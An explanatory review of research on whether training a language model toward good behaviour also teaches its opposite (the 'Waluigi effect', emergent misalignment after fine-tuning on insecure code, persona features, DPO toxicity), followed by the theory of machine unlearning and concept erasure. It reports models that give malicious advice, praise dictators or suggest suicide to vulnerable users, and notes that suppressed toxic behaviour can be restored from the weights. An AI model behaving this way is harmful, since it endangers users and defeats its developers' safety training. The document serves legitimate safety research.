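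*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way that training a model only to predict text can produce a truth direction. The researchers trained a one-layer model on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. In such text, recognising that the last statement was false helps to predict the next. The model first memorised individual facts within a few steps. Over a much longer period, it learned to separate true from false statements along a line, which lowered its prediction error further. The researchers found a matching pattern in language models trained on ordinary text.

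A language model can learn both ends of a contrast without being trained as a classifier, because its training text contains both. If researchers later train the model towards a trait and then find both ends, this is not evidence that the later training taught it the opposite, unless they also measured the direction before that training.

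## Training experiments: does teaching a property also teach its opposite?

In 2023, Cleo Nardo, who writes about AI safety, proposed the Waluigi effect, the best-known version of the claim about production. It concerns desirable properties and their exact opposites. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of the hero Luigi. Nardo calls a sincerely polite chatbot a luigi, and a character that only pretends to be polite a waluigi.

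### Nardo's arguments and the replies

Nardo pictures a language model as a weighted mixture of the characters who might have written the text so far. Training or prompting shifts the weights. To pick out one character among all those on the internet, developers have to specify many traits, such as politeness, honesty and political moderation, and each of these is a complicated idea. Reversing the traits afterwards takes only a change of sign for each. Nardo expresses this with Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that produces something:

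K(waluigi | luigi) ≪ K(waluigi).

In words, the opposite character takes a long description from scratch but a very short one once the original is available.

The other arguments are about the training text. Fiction pairs heroes with villains, so a character with the opposite traits is likely to follow a careful description of a hero. Rules also tend to appear near examples of people breaking them. If a forum has a rule against discussing pink elephants, a reader can guess that its members have been discussing them.

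Critics found gaps in each step. A pretrained model already has a short description of rudeness, because "rude" is a common word, so politeness training doesn't make rudeness any simpler to describe. At most, the complexity argument applies to elaborate characters that are new to the model. Many properties also lack an exact opposite, since the opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist, an atheist or a nihilist.

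The mixture argument supports the claim that training for politeness can make hidden rudeness much more likely, but not that it makes rudeness more likely overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before training sincerely polite characters have 1% of the weight, rude characters who pretend to be polite have 0.01%, openly rude characters have 1%, and characters who are neither polite nor rude have the rest. Training then eliminates every character who doesn't behave politely. Sincere characters end up with 99.01% of the weight and pretenders with 0.99%, a 99-fold increase for the pretenders. But the total share of rude characters, open and hidden, has fallen slightly, from 1.01% to 0.99%.

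Nardo also conjectured that long conversations tend to end with the model acting as the waluigi, because one rude reply rules out a sincere luigi, while a polite reply never rules out a waluigi pretending to be one. A commenter answered with a calculation in which the luigi always outputs A, the waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability, and the two start with equal weights. Every A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi, and the chance that a B ever appears is only 50%. Another commenter replied that a real model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If the limit is ten outputs, the waluigi's weight can't fall below 1 in 1,025, so a B will eventually appear. The dispute is about conversation length, however, and would arise whether the character came from a prompt or from training.

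Nardo's evidence was also thin, relying heavily on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile in some conversations in early 2023. Critics pointed out that poor fine-tuning could explain this, and that ChatGPT's fine-tuning seemed to make it harder to provoke. More capable models also follow stranger instructions, which can be mistaken for a Waluigi effect. Because fine-tuning is tiny compared with pretraining, it may change how a model uses its knowledge without adding to it. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) nevertheless calls the effect an empirical phenomenon and offers a formal mechanism, in which a trained model is a combination of several subagents. The mechanism explains how the effect could occur, but measurements are needed to establish that it does.

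### What would settle the question

Researchers would need to compare a copy trained to be polite with both the original model and a second copy trained, on the same amount of data, towards an unrelated property such as brevity. If Nardo is right, the polite copy should become rude more readily than the other two models when all three are given the same prompts, steering or rude training examples.

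The brief copy is necessary because fine-tuning can disturb a model regardless of what the training data contains. OpenAI researchers found that the company's chat model GPT-4o started becoming mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of fine-tuning on harmless text written by people.

The conclusion also depends on how the models are compared. Suppose a hundred rude examples raise the original model's rate of rude replies from 10% to 50%, and the polite copy's from 1% to 40%. The polite copy's rate has grown fortyfold and the original's only fivefold, but the polite copy is still rude less often. Nardo's claim requires the polite copy to end up with the higher rate.

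No study described here carried out this exact design. Several come close enough to narrow the possibilities.

### A forbidden word

The first study, *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), looked for waluigis among a model's parts. The researchers told Llama-2-chat, a family of chat models from Meta, to answer factual questions truthfully in one word while avoiding a forbidden word. For example, one question was which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in, and the forbidden word could be "California", the right answer, or "Florida", a wrong one. On average, forbidding the right answer cut the odds of the model giving it by a factor of more than 1,000.

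The researchers split the 7-billion-weight model into 1,057 components whose outputs add up to its final activations. They took a component's output from the prompt that forbade "California", inserted it into the run that forbade "Florida", and measured how far the odds of "California" fell. Inserting the outputs of the 35 most suppressive components lowered the odds as much as inserting all 1,057. The same effect took 36 components in the 13-billion-weight version and 34 in the 70-billion-weight version.

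The ten most important attention components placed an average of 19.6% of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with 0.9% for the rest. So the model has to attend to a word to avoid it, which made it easy to mislead. With the harmless word "floor" forbidden, the model answered "California" with a probability of 96.3%. Describing the model as an assistant "from California" lowered that probability to 17.7%, because the suppressing components reacted to the mention of California.

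Suppression also weakened sharply when the researchers inserted the last components in the ranking. They suggest that these are "Waluigi components", which raise the forbidden word's probability while the others lower it. One reader proposed instead that such components may only correct the model's overconfidence, for example by keeping the forbidden word's probability at one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred thousand, and might never make it a likely answer.

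Even if the first explanation is right, the finding does not test Nardo's claim. The ban came from a prompt, so the experiment did not compare the model before and after training. Llama-2 had also learned the correct answer, "California", before the ban.

### Insecure code and general malice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a much larger reversal. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security holes, which the answers didn't disclose. The resulting model gave malicious advice and praised dictators in response to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

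Betley and colleagues did not see this effect in two control models, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for a security course. The second control is more informative because its code is nearly the same as in the main experiment, and mainly the apparent intention differs.

This could be an example of Nardo's change of sign, since developers had trained GPT-4o to be helpful and harmless, and narrow training then reversed its behaviour on many subjects at once. But the same narrow training might change a model that had never had safety training just as easily. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, compares the two kinds of model.

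The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, and none of the sets of correct answers did. They then repeated the training on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had been trained with refusals of harmful requests filtered out and rewarded for answering everything. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o, so safety training had made no meaningful difference to the result.

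A second comparison was evidence against the Waluigi effect. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from two versions of o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. It was also often easier to jailbreak (trick into breaking its rules) in the subjects where it still refused requests. If safety training had taught o3-mini how to be harmful, the safety-trained version should have become more misaligned.

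These results come closest to the experiment that would settle the question, but they have limits. Both versions had been trained to be helpful, so the comparison tests only the effect of safety training, not Nardo's broader case of a model trained to play a good character. The helpful-only GPT-4o was also not a neutral starting point, because it already scored 7% for misalignment. This was partly because it suggested suicide to vulnerable users, which the researchers think was probably an unintended result of the helpful-only training. Finally, the reinforcement-learning result may reflect habits more than knowledge, because a safety-trained model produces fewer harmful answers to reinforce.

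### Where the villain comes from

Wang and colleagues also looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o by training a sparse autoencoder on its activations for pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. From the thousand whose activation rose most after bad training, they selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Steering the original GPT-4o towards any of these produced malicious answers, and steering the misaligned models away from them reduced misalignment.

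The strongest feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, and one to sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense. The researchers propose that the model learns many characters in pretraining, including villains. When the training data contain bad advice, the model can predict it effectively by strengthening its representation of a villain, but villains also behave badly on other subjects, so the model does too. This resembles the argument from fiction, except that the model doesn't have to be trained to be good first.

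Reinforcement learning produced the same effect, which supports the idea. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than thousands of written answers, so the researchers infer that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Nardo may therefore have been right that the reversal is easy, but for the wrong reason.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of emergent misalignment in four models with public weights. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models nearly back to their starting rates. When the researchers traced the features in a million web documents from an open pretraining collection, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The features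 therefore likely originate in pretraining. A stronger test would be to train a model without those documents and see whether the features still form.

Nadaf measured the structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba, before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same reply under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected only the described speaker, a contrast similar to the one that produces persona vectors. For each of four subjects (medicine, money, sport and code), he kept the four main directions of difference in the model's 5,120-dimensional activations. These sets of directions overlapped by 0.513 on a scale where random sets would average 0.0008, so the model stored much the same contrast for all four subjects.

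When he blocked this small space throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random space of the same size changed nothing. But blocking the small space also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which left it nothing to generalise, so the effect was not specific to broad misalignment. Adding the contrast to the model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

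He also tried to repeat the comparison with code for a security course. The first step of training on insecure code moved the model's probabilities towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same step on the course version. But in 400 free-form answers from each model, the insecure-code models were misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the security-course models 4.5% to 8.0%. So on this smaller model, the control that defines emergent misalignment did not show a difference in the expected direction.

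The Waluigi effect remains possible despite Nadaf's measurements, because Alibaba had already trained this model to be a well-behaved assistant, and that training could have created the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) makes this less likely. They recorded activations on the test questions alone, both in models that had only been pretrained and in the chat versions made from them. Activations from either stage could predict how aligned the answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. So at least part of the pattern was present before anyone trained the models to be good, though predicting the behaviour doesn't show that the same structure causes it.

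Researchers still disagree about why training a model on bad advice about one subject also changes its behaviour on others. Nadaf contrasts two families of explanation. In the first, the model infers from the bad advice what kind of author wrote it, and this inference affects its behaviour on every subject. In the second, training happens to change directions that also govern unrelated behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research suggesting that general malice is a more stable solution than malice confined to one subject and fits the training data better. Zhang and colleagues tried several training schedules to find a narrower solution, but no strong run fitted the data as well while staying better aligned.

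*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause of the misalignment contested and cites evidence that its measured rate changes substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold. Some answers that seem malicious may instead reflect a general loss of ability, so the paper compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and reports capability and coherence alongside misalignment.

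The change is also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that they had trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned. So few steps are unlikely to have taught the model good behavior from scratch, so it evidently still had the capacity for it, just as it had the capacity for malice before it was trained on insecure code. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so its general misalignment had decreased more than the narrow habit that caused it.

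### Toxicity after preference training

So far, the models moved from good behaviour to bad. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined training in the desirable direction. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of continuations without a separate reward model. Let y₊ be the preferred continuation and y₋ the rejected one. Using ρ for the original model's probabilities, π for those of the model in training, and σ for the sigmoid function, the error for one pair is

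−log σ(β log [π(y₊)/ρ(y₊)] − β log [π(y₋)/ρ(y₋)]).

The DPO error falls when training raises the probability of y₊ or lowers that of y₋, relative to the original model. Contrary to one objection to Nardo, this form of preference training does supply a gradient from examples of the bad behaviour. That gradient lowers the probability of those examples. But the error depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't specifically reward the model for erasing whatever produces toxic text.

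The model was the 24-layer version of GPT-2. The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, using 561,808 comments from a Jigsaw dataset, and it classified 94% of unseen comments correctly. They then used the method of Dathathri and colleagues to make GPT-2 write toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences, following the probe's gradient towards higher toxicity. They built 24,576 pairs, each with a toxic and an ordinary continuation of the same sentence, but training stopped improving after about 6,000.

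They tested the models on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text and scored the results with Perspective API. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Original, probe's direction subtracted | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, seven units amplified | 0.458 | 23.3 |

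To find out how DPO had worked, Lee and colleagues looked at the small networks in each layer. The output of such a network is a sum over its units,

Σ σ(k · x) v,

where x is the incoming activation vector and σ now stands for the unit's non-linear function. Each unit has a vector k that determines how active it is and a vector v that it adds to the model's activations. The researchers had identified 128 units whose v pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe, and many of these promoted insults or obscenities.

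DPO left these units almost unchanged. Throughout the network, the weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted x, which lowered k · x and made the toxic units less active. The researchers conclude that the model bypasses its toxic units but can still use them.

They then multiplied k by ten in the seven units closest to the probe, and toxicity returned to 0.458. This probably worked by amplifying the activity that DPO had left in those units. Multiplying k by ten never changes the sign of k · x, so a unit that is fully off stays off, while one that is still slightly active becomes about ten times as active. For the same reason, the formula as written contradicts their explanation that larger k vectors widen the range of activations that switch the units on.

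The effect of amplifying seven toxic units is good evidence that the means to produce toxic text survived DPO. It is weaker evidence of how DPO works, because amplifying those units might make any version of GPT-2 more toxic, regardless of what DPO had done to it.

For the same reason, the last row of the table cannot support the Waluigi effect. Toxicity after amplification was almost the same as before DPO (0.458 compared with 0.453), so there is no sign that learning to avoid toxic text made GPT-2 better at writing it. Amplifying the original model in the same way would have tested this directly, but Lee and colleagues did not report that result. A score of 0.7 would have meant that DPO made toxicity harder to elicit, while 0.3 would have favoured Nardo's view that such training makes it easier.

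The experiment also links recognising toxic text to producing it, because a single direction in GPT-2's activations could be used to detect toxic comments, to generate them and, when subtracted, to reduce them. A model deprived of toxic text during pretraining should therefore become worse at recognising abuse as well as at writing it. Preference training avoids much of that loss because it leaves the knowledge in place, but this also means that someone with access to the weights can bring the toxic output back.

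### Created, already present or left behind

None of these experiments showed that training towards a property creates knowledge of its opposite. The strongest evidence that the opposite was already present comes from the villain features. Researchers could activate them in models that had no harmful fine-tuning, the stories associated with them occur in pretraining text, and GPT-4o became malicious just as easily without safety training. Lee and colleagues' toxic units were also in GPT-2 before DPO, and their survival afterwards shows only that DPO did not remove them. Knowledge of the forbidden word was also present from the start.

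A weaker form of Nardo's idea remains open. Training might add no knowledge but still sharpen an existing contrast between good and bad characters, or favour a bad character who pretends to be good over one who is openly bad. The reinforcement-learning result counts against this for safety training in o3-mini, but none of these experiments compared a pretrained model, a chat model and a control under the same prompts.

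## Theory of removal: what can be proved

Preference training made GPT-2 much less toxic but left its toxic units almost unchanged, so a model's outputs are a poor guide to what it has retained. A proof about the removal procedure would be better evidence, and such proofs exist for some models and some kinds of removal.

### Subtracting an example exactly

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. According to *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026), they wanted an updated model to have exactly the same output distribution as one trained from scratch without the deleted data. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes their method as updating a small number of sums calculated from the training data. Suppose a naive Bayes filter's training data includes 400 toxic comments, 60 of which contain the word "idiot". The filter estimates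 the word's frequency among toxic comments as 60/400. To delete one of the 60, an engineer subtracts 1 from both counts and gets 59/399, exactly the estimate that retraining would give.

Neural networks don't allow this, because each step of gradient descent depends on the current weights, and those depend on every earlier batch. Deleting a comment from the tenth batch would change the gradients in every later batch. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that the method based on sums is guaranteed to work only if the learning algorithm's queries to the data are fixed in advance. No efficient algorithm of that kind exists for deep networks.

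They instead proposed limiting how far an example's influence can spread. In their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), engineers divide the data into shards, train a separate network on each, and combine the networks' predictions, for example by majority vote. Each comment then affects only one network. Within a shard, the training program adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each slice. To delete a comment, engineers retrain its network from the last copy saved before the comment was added.

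With 20 shards, a single deletion affects one network, so retraining takes at most 5% of the compute of full training. If each network goes through its data once, the deleted comment is on average halfway through, so the expected figure is about 2.5%. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) uses the same reasoning and adds that predictions take more compute, because every input has to go through all 20 networks.

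The saving shrinks when many deletions arrive together, because they usually fall in different shards. The table gives results for 20 shards of 50 slices each. The third column is the average number of shards that the deletions would affect if spread at random.

| Dataset | Deletions | Shards hit | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63 times | under 2 |
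| SVHN | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45 times | under 2 |
| ImageNet | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36 times | 19.45 |

The large loss in accuracy on ImageNet arose because each network was trained on only a twentieth of the data for a difficult task. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points by starting from networks already trained on other data, but the guarantee doesn't cover that earlier data.

SISA is exact because it still involves retraining, though less of it. It must be set up before training begins, so it can't be used to remove something from a single large network that has already been trained.

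### Removal within a margin of error

Most later work accepts an approximate match. Training is random, since the starting weights and the order of the batches vary, so the comparison has to be between two distributions of models. Let A(D) be the model that results from training on the dataset D, let S be the forget set, and let U be the removal procedure. Triantafillou and colleagues credit the following definition to a 2021 paper by Neel and others. For every set R of possible models,

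Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ,

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ.

No test can distinguish a model that went through the removal procedure from one retrained without the data much better than chance. Suppose a commenter has a test for whether a model was trained on her comments, and it wrongly flags 5% of models retrained without them. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, the test will flag at most 5.5% of the models that went through the removal procedure. If ε is 1, the limit is 13.6%. The small number δ allows for rare failures of the bound. When ε and δ are both zero, the removal is exact.

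Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, proved a guarantee of this kind for linear models such as logistic regression, trained with a penalty on large weights. At the end of training, the examples' gradients (together with the penalty's) add up to zero. Taking one example away leaves an imbalance, and the method corrects it with one step,

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ,

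where w* is the trained weight vector, Δ is the removed example's contribution to the gradient, and H measures how sharply the remaining error curves.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, and training minimises half the sum of squared distances from w to the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with no penalty. The best w is their mean, 3. To remove the 6, we calculate its gradient, 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature of the remaining error, which is 2. Adding the gradient divided by the curvature to w gives 3 − 3/2 = 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

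The step is exact here because the error is quadratic. In logistic regression the curvature changes along the way, which leaves a small discrepancy. Guo and colleagues proved a limit on its size, but even a small discrepancy can reveal the deleted example. Suppose a filter has one weight per word, all starting at zero, and a word occurs in only one training comment. If removing that comment reduces the word's weight from 0.5 to 0.001, the weights are almost identical to those of a retrained filter. But retraining without the comment would leave that weight at exactly zero, so the remaining 0.001 reveals that the comment was in the training data.

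Their solution adds a random term to the training error from the start. Retrained models then differ from one another by chance, which hides the discrepancy. A smaller ε requires more randomness, which usually lowers accuracy. In the worst case, the discrepancy grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so the owner eventually has to retrain.

The approximation can be poor if the model has about as many weights as training examples. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) examined this case for logistic regression. After one step, the distance from the exactly retrained weights shrank in proportion to p^(−0.5), where p is the number of weights, and after two steps in proportion to p^(−1.5). If the problem is a hundred times larger, the error is therefore ten times smaller after one step and a thousand times smaller after two.

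Some researchers question whether approximate removal is removal. Training with differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the model. Guo and colleagues observe that a model trained this way already satisfies their definition without any removal step, although most such models lose a lot of accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this as a substitute for removal because the example still contributes something and, in their view, forgetting requires a contribution of zero. The definition can't settle this disagreement, because somebody has to decide how large an ε a person who requested deletion should accept.

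The theory is less encouraging for deep networks. The proof by Guo and colleagues relies on an error surface with a single lowest point, which deep networks lack. It can cover a network's last layer, provided that the earlier layers were not trained on the deleted example. Other certified methods make no assumptions about how the network was trained, but *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) argues that such general methods can hardly be much faster than retraining. A procedure that works from any starting weights in a fixed number of steps should also work from useless ones, and it would then amount to training a good model from scratch. The paper calls this a tension rather than an impossibility, because a slightly less reliable model might take far fewer steps to train.

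### A perfect match can still know the answer

Data removal leaves intact whatever a model can still learn from the retain set, such as the circles that the model of simple shapes still recognised, including facts it can infer. Suppose the forget set is one page giving a chemist's year of birth, and the retain set includes the fact that she is the twin sister of a man born in 1961. A model retrained without the page may still infer the year. A removal procedure with ε and δ both zero would have to preserve that ability, because it has to match the retrained model.

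A model's failure to answer questions about the forget set is therefore the wrong measure of data removal. Yoon and colleagues note that a retrained model may answer some of these questions partly correctly, so a model that refuses them all differs from the retrained model and fails the test.

Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a definition of knowledge removal in the same notation. Let S_full be every training example that captures a concept, and let the forget set S be some representative examples of that concept. The model U(A(D), S, D) should be indistinguishable from A(D∖S_full). If S contains every example of the concept, this is the same as data removal.

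In practice, people can seldom list S_full, and the forget set S may fit two concepts, such as insults in general and one forum's slang. The removal procedure receives the same model, forget set and training data for both concepts, so it must produce the same result. But the retrained model it should match is different for each concept, so no procedure can match both unless someone also specifies which concept to remove.

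Facts also lack clear boundaries. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop outputting that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. In the chemist example, someone would have to decide whether the page about her brother belongs to S_full.

### Erasing a concept from activations

A different approach removes a concept from the network's activations, without considering the training data. Removal can be proved here because the goal is much narrower. The goal is only that a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, can no longer detect the concept.

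An early method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, removes the direction the probe used, and repeats this on what is left. It can take many rounds and remove much besides the concept. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) tested INLP on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in BERT's activations. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than always guessing the most common one. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed only 17 dimensions.

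LEACE rests on the theorem that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The theorem holds for all convex error measures, including the one normally used to train classifiers. With a convex measure, a probe's average error over a class is at least the error at its average score for that class. For a linear probe, that average score is the score at the class mean. If the means coincide, every class therefore has the same average score, and always guessing that score does at least as well as the probe. If the means differ, starting from the best constant guess and shifting the probe's weights slightly along the difference lowers the usual training error.

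Many transformations make the class means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the average squared change. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall mean activation. W rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations, P keeps only the part that separates the classes, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For two classes whose means differ by d, and with an invertible covariance matrix Σ for all the activations together, the formula simplifies to

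r(x) = x − d [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

Take a layer with two activations, x₁ and x₂. Toxic comments have a mean of (1, 0) and harmless ones a mean of (−1, 0), and the two classes are equally common. Within each class, both activations have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. The gap between the classes adds 1 to the overall variance of x₁, so Σ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The fraction in the formula, multiplied by d, then comes to (x₁ − 0.5x₂, 0), and subtracting it gives

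r(x₁, x₂) = (0.5x₂, x₂).

Both class means move to (0, 0). Setting x₁ to zero would also make them equal, but it would change the activations more, by an average squared distance of 2 compared with 1.75 for LEACE. LEACE replaces x₁ with the best linear guess based on x₂, which keeps whatever part of x₁ is unrelated to toxicity and predictable from x₂.

A toxic comment at (1.4, 0.6) and a harmless one at (−0.8, 0.6) both end up at (0.3, 0.6). Erasing "toxic" and erasing "not toxic" are therefore the same operation: swapping the labels reverses the sign of d, which occurs twice in the formula and cancels. With this method nobody can remove a concept and keep its negation. (In the skin-lesion experiment, one half of a contrast did survive, but there the penalty applied to only one of the network's two outputs.)

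As with classifiers, what LEACE removes depends on the contrast class. If the other comments had a mean of (1, −2) instead, LEACE would have removed the difference in x₂ and left x₁ unchanged, so x₁ would still distinguish toxic comments from the original harmless ones.

### What linear erasure misses

Suppose one class follows N(0,1) and the other N(0,9), so the means are equal but the second class is more spread out. LEACE makes no change, because by its criterion the concept is already absent. But a rule that assigns every x between −1.57 and 1.57 to the first class and everything else to the second is right about 74% of the time. A non-linear probe or the later layers of a network could learn this rule.

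Even a linear rule can do better than chance here. Assigning every x above 1.57 to the second class and the rest to the first is correct 62% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex error measure. A linear probe trained in the usual way would end up with a weight of zero and so would not find this rule.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can protect activations against every non-linear probe without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

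Their experiments suggest that linear erasure has real but incomplete effects. They removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies and then used the activations to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also measured how much the rate of correct predictions differed between women and men in the same profession, and this gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they trained a new profession classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose again to 0.158.

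Erasing a concept damages a network that depends on it. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, starting from the first because each change affects the layers after it. The model's prediction error on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting each word from its overall frequency (2.90). Some of the older method's damage therefore came from the method itself rather than the loss of the concept. LEACE leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can skip the erasure.

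Related concepts create another conflict. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider a hospital that wants to share activations from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients have a chest tube. Tubes and collapsed lungs often occur together. Let m₁ and m₀ be the mean activations with and without a collapsed lung, and suppose that, among patients with the same diagnosis, a tube makes no difference to the mean. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a collapsed lung among those who have a tube, and π₀ the share among those who don't. The overall means for patients with and without tubes then differ by

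(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

LEACE makes this difference zero. If π₁ and π₀ are unequal, m₁ must equal m₀, and linear probes can no longer detect the collapsed lung. So an eraser that satisfies LEACE's condition and preserves the diagnosis must leave tubes detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. This applies to SPLINCE, which *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes as combining LEACE's condition with another that preserves the covariance with the task.

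He and colleagues found this leftover information in practice. After LEACE, chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They proposed a variant that equalizes the mean representations of patients with and without tubes within each diagnosis, but keeps the overall association between tubes and diagnosis. With this variant, linear probes for the diagnosis regained most of the accuracy they had lost, and tubes were about as detectable within each diagnosis as with LEACE. But because the association remains, the diagnosis still helps predict whether a patient has a tube. If 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung and 30% of the others do, the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.75. Developers of a toxicity filter must also choose whether to keep such an association when comments that mention a certain group are more often toxic than others.

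He and colleagues also warn about a common way of checking erasure. LEACE makes the means equal on the data used to fit it, so a fully trained linear probe will always fail on those data. This failure is not evidence that the erasure works on new inputs.

### Why the final weights prove nothing

A company that claims to have removed somebody's data cannot prove it by publishing the new weights, because different datasets can produce the same model. For example, the mean of 1, 2 and 6 is 3, and so is the mean of 2, 3 and 4, so nobody can tell from a model that stores only the mean whether 6 was in its training data. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that the same data can also produce different weights, because training involves randomness. Verifying a removal therefore requires evidence of how the company produced the weights, such as a record of the retraining.

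*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) showed that such coincidences can also make removal impossible when the procedure receives only the trained model and the forget set. For example, a classifier that stores the smallest positive example it has seen will store 2 whether it was trained on positive examples at 2, 3 and 9 or at 2, 8 and 9. Retraining without the 2 would give 3 in the first case and 8 in the second. The removal procedure receives the same model and forget set in both cases, so it can't give the right answer in both.

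For one standard version of the support vector machine, they proved that no such procedure can keep the model usable and also guarantee any fixed ε for all datasets. The only way around this is for the model to store more information about its training data. If the n training examples come from N possible positions, the simple classifier stores about log(N/n) bits about them, and supporting up to m deletions takes on the order of m log(N/n) bits. With a million positions and a thousand examples, ordinary use takes about 10 bits, and supporting up to a hundred deletions takes roughly 1,000. A model that supports deletion may therefore have to store more about its data than an ordinary one.

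This doesn't contradict the earlier guarantees. Guo and colleagues' correction step uses the retained data to calculate the curvature, and SISA keeps the data and saved copies of the weights.

### When the order of training matters

Language models usually train in stages, for example on general text, then instructions, then refusals. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines removal procedures that use only gradients on the forget set and ignore the order of the stages. The simplest is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the error on the forget set.

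Their proof concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders and end up with weights that differ by Δ₀. Both then go through gradient ascent on the same forget set. When we subtract one model's update from the other's, the labels cancel, and after t steps the difference is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗΔ₀,

where I is the identity matrix and M depends only on the forget set's inputs and the size of the steps. Any difference along the directions that those inputs span grows exponentially. With a single weight, M = 0.1 and a starting difference of 0.01, the models are 1.17 apart after 50 steps. They cannot both stay close to the same retrained model.

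The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that both models have the same target, but a fairer target for each might be a model retrained in the same order as the original. Those two targets would differ, so some divergence between the models would be correct, but not a gap that keeps growing. Gradient ascent also has no end point in this setting, so even a single model would eventually move away from any target, whatever its training order. Engineers avoid this by stopping early.

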